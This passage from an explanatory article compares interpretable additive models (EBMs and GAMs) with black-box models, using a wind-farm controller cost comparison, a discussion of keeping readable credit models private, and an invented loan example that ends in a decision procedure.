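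Experts cut the full EBM from five curves and ten pair terms to one curve and six pair terms, keeping only effects they could justify to the grid operator and the wind farm. In the full model, for example, output above plan earlier in the period pushed the controller to produce even more. This makes sense if the controller is deliberately deviating from the plan, but the deviation may come from a bad wind forecast. The experts replaced that curve with a pair term that also accounts for the forecast error. In one version, the researchers also gave more weight during training to actions that had earned more than a simple price rule would have.

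The table shows the average cost per megawatt of capacity for each 15-minute period in the last six months of 2023.

| Controller | Cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No control | €3.22 | |
| Simple price rule | €1.47 | 54% |
| Imitating tree, three levels | €0.75 | 77% |
| Full EBM | €0.36 | 89% |
| Experts' EBM | €0.63 | 80% |
| Experts' EBM, weighted training | €0.58 | 82% |
| Neural network | €0.21 | 93% |

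If these averages held for a year, the weighted experts' EBM would cost the farm about €4.8 million more than the neural network, but save €11.5 million compared with the price rule. About 60% of the €4.8 million comes from replacing the full EBM with the experts' version, and the rest from replacing the network with the full EBM. The results come from a simulator based on historical data, so a real farm might save less.

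The experts' EBMs explained only 57% of the variance in the network's actions but achieved most of its savings. When an additive model will replace the network it imitates, its results therefore matter more than how closely it matches the network. Its curves then describe the controller in use exactly, even where the network would have acted differently.

The researchers also learned about the market from the curves, which showed that the EBM cut output unusually sharply when the estimated price was between −€150 and −€200 per megawatt-hour. They checked the data and found that the final price was more likely to be negative when the estimate was in that range, possibly because other producers only react at even lower prices.

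### Readable models that stay private

A company may choose a black box because it fears that competitors would copy a readable model. Zhong and colleagues argue that it can use a readable model without publishing it. Its staff can inspect the whole model, while a rejected applicant receives a reason that is true but narrower than the real rule. For example, if the model rejects anyone with an income below $5,000, the company can give the reason "income below $5,000 and savings below $5,000". The model does reject everyone who fits that description, but the applicant can't tell that income alone was enough.

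One method looks for extra conditions that apply to as few people as possible, so that each explanation reveals little about the model. It was designed for sets of if-then rules, but a GAM whose curves have only a few steps can be converted into such rules. On two of three credit datasets, people trying to copy the model generally needed more attempts than if they had been given its actual rules.

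This secrecy harms applicants, because someone who receives the narrow reason might increase their savings and be rejected again. Outsiders also can't check the whole model for unfair curves, so a regulator would still need access to it.

### An invented loan decision

In an example with invented numbers, a lender tests two models on 10,000 past loans, of which 500 defaulted. Each model rejects the 1,000 applicants it scores as riskiest. The black box rejects 250 of the defaulters and the GAM 240, so the GAM approves ten more people who default and rejects ten more who would have repaid. If a default costs $8,000 and a repaid loan earns $800, using the GAM costs the lender $88,000 more for every 10,000 applications.

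The difference between the black box and the GAM may be due to chance. Suppose the black box catches 35 defaults that the GAM misses, and the GAM catches 25 that the black box misses. The difference of ten has a standard error of about √60 = 7.7, so a new sample could reverse it.

Now suppose the difference is real, but someone reading the GAM notices a sharp drop in risk for people with zero years in their current job. An old computer system had stored unknown values as zero. Most of these records came from branches where staff interviewed customers before lending, and the lender now takes all applications online. If the lender left the curve uncorrected, it would approve 200 people in every 10,000 whom it should reject. If a fifth of them default, the lender loses an average of 0.2 × $8,000 − 0.8 × $800 = $960 per loan, or $192,000 in total. The test didn't reveal the problem because the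 test loans came from the same branches.

The black box has probably learned the same pattern, and a post-hoc plot might reveal it too. What the GAM adds is therefore

(chance of finding the fault in the GAM − chance of finding it in the black box) × cost of the fault

The GAM pays for its lower accuracy if this exceeds $88,000:

| Wrongly approved applicants | Cost of the fault | Required rise in the chance of finding it |
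|---|---|---|
| 100 | $96,000 | 92 percentage points |
| 200 | $192,000 | 46 percentage points |
| 400 | $384,000 | 23 percentage points |

In Kaur and colleagues' study, only four of 11 practitioners questioned a planted spike, and some of them were looking at explanations of a black box. If the fault costs $192,000, one quick look at the curves is therefore unlikely to justify the GAM, but careful review by several people might. The calculation also assumes a single fault that lasts as long as the model. More faults would favour the GAM, while defaults that soon exposed the fault anyway would favour the black box.

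### A decision procedure

1. Put a price on each kind of error, then compare a GAM with the strongest available black box on the same data. If the GAM's disadvantage is small or could easily be chance, deploy the GAM. If there are no correct answers to train on, fit the GAM by imitation and compare the results of using each model.
2. If the disadvantage is large, name the people who will read the curves and write down what they can change: the data, a curve, the list of features, or the decision in a single case. A doctor who can overrule one prediction but can't get a faulty curve corrected will face the same fault with the next patient. If nobody has the time and authority to act on the curves, the main remaining argument for the GAM is a duty to give exact reasons.
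3. Plant realistic faults in a copy of the data. Have some of these people look for them in the GAM's curves and others in explanations of the black box. Multiply the difference in their success rates by the likely cost of a fault, and compare the result with the cost of the GAM's lower accuracy.
4. If the GAM comes out ahead, deploy it and measure its accuracy again after every edit. If the black box does, deploy it, tell users that its explanations are approximate, and keep reading the GAM to find errors in the data that both models learned from.
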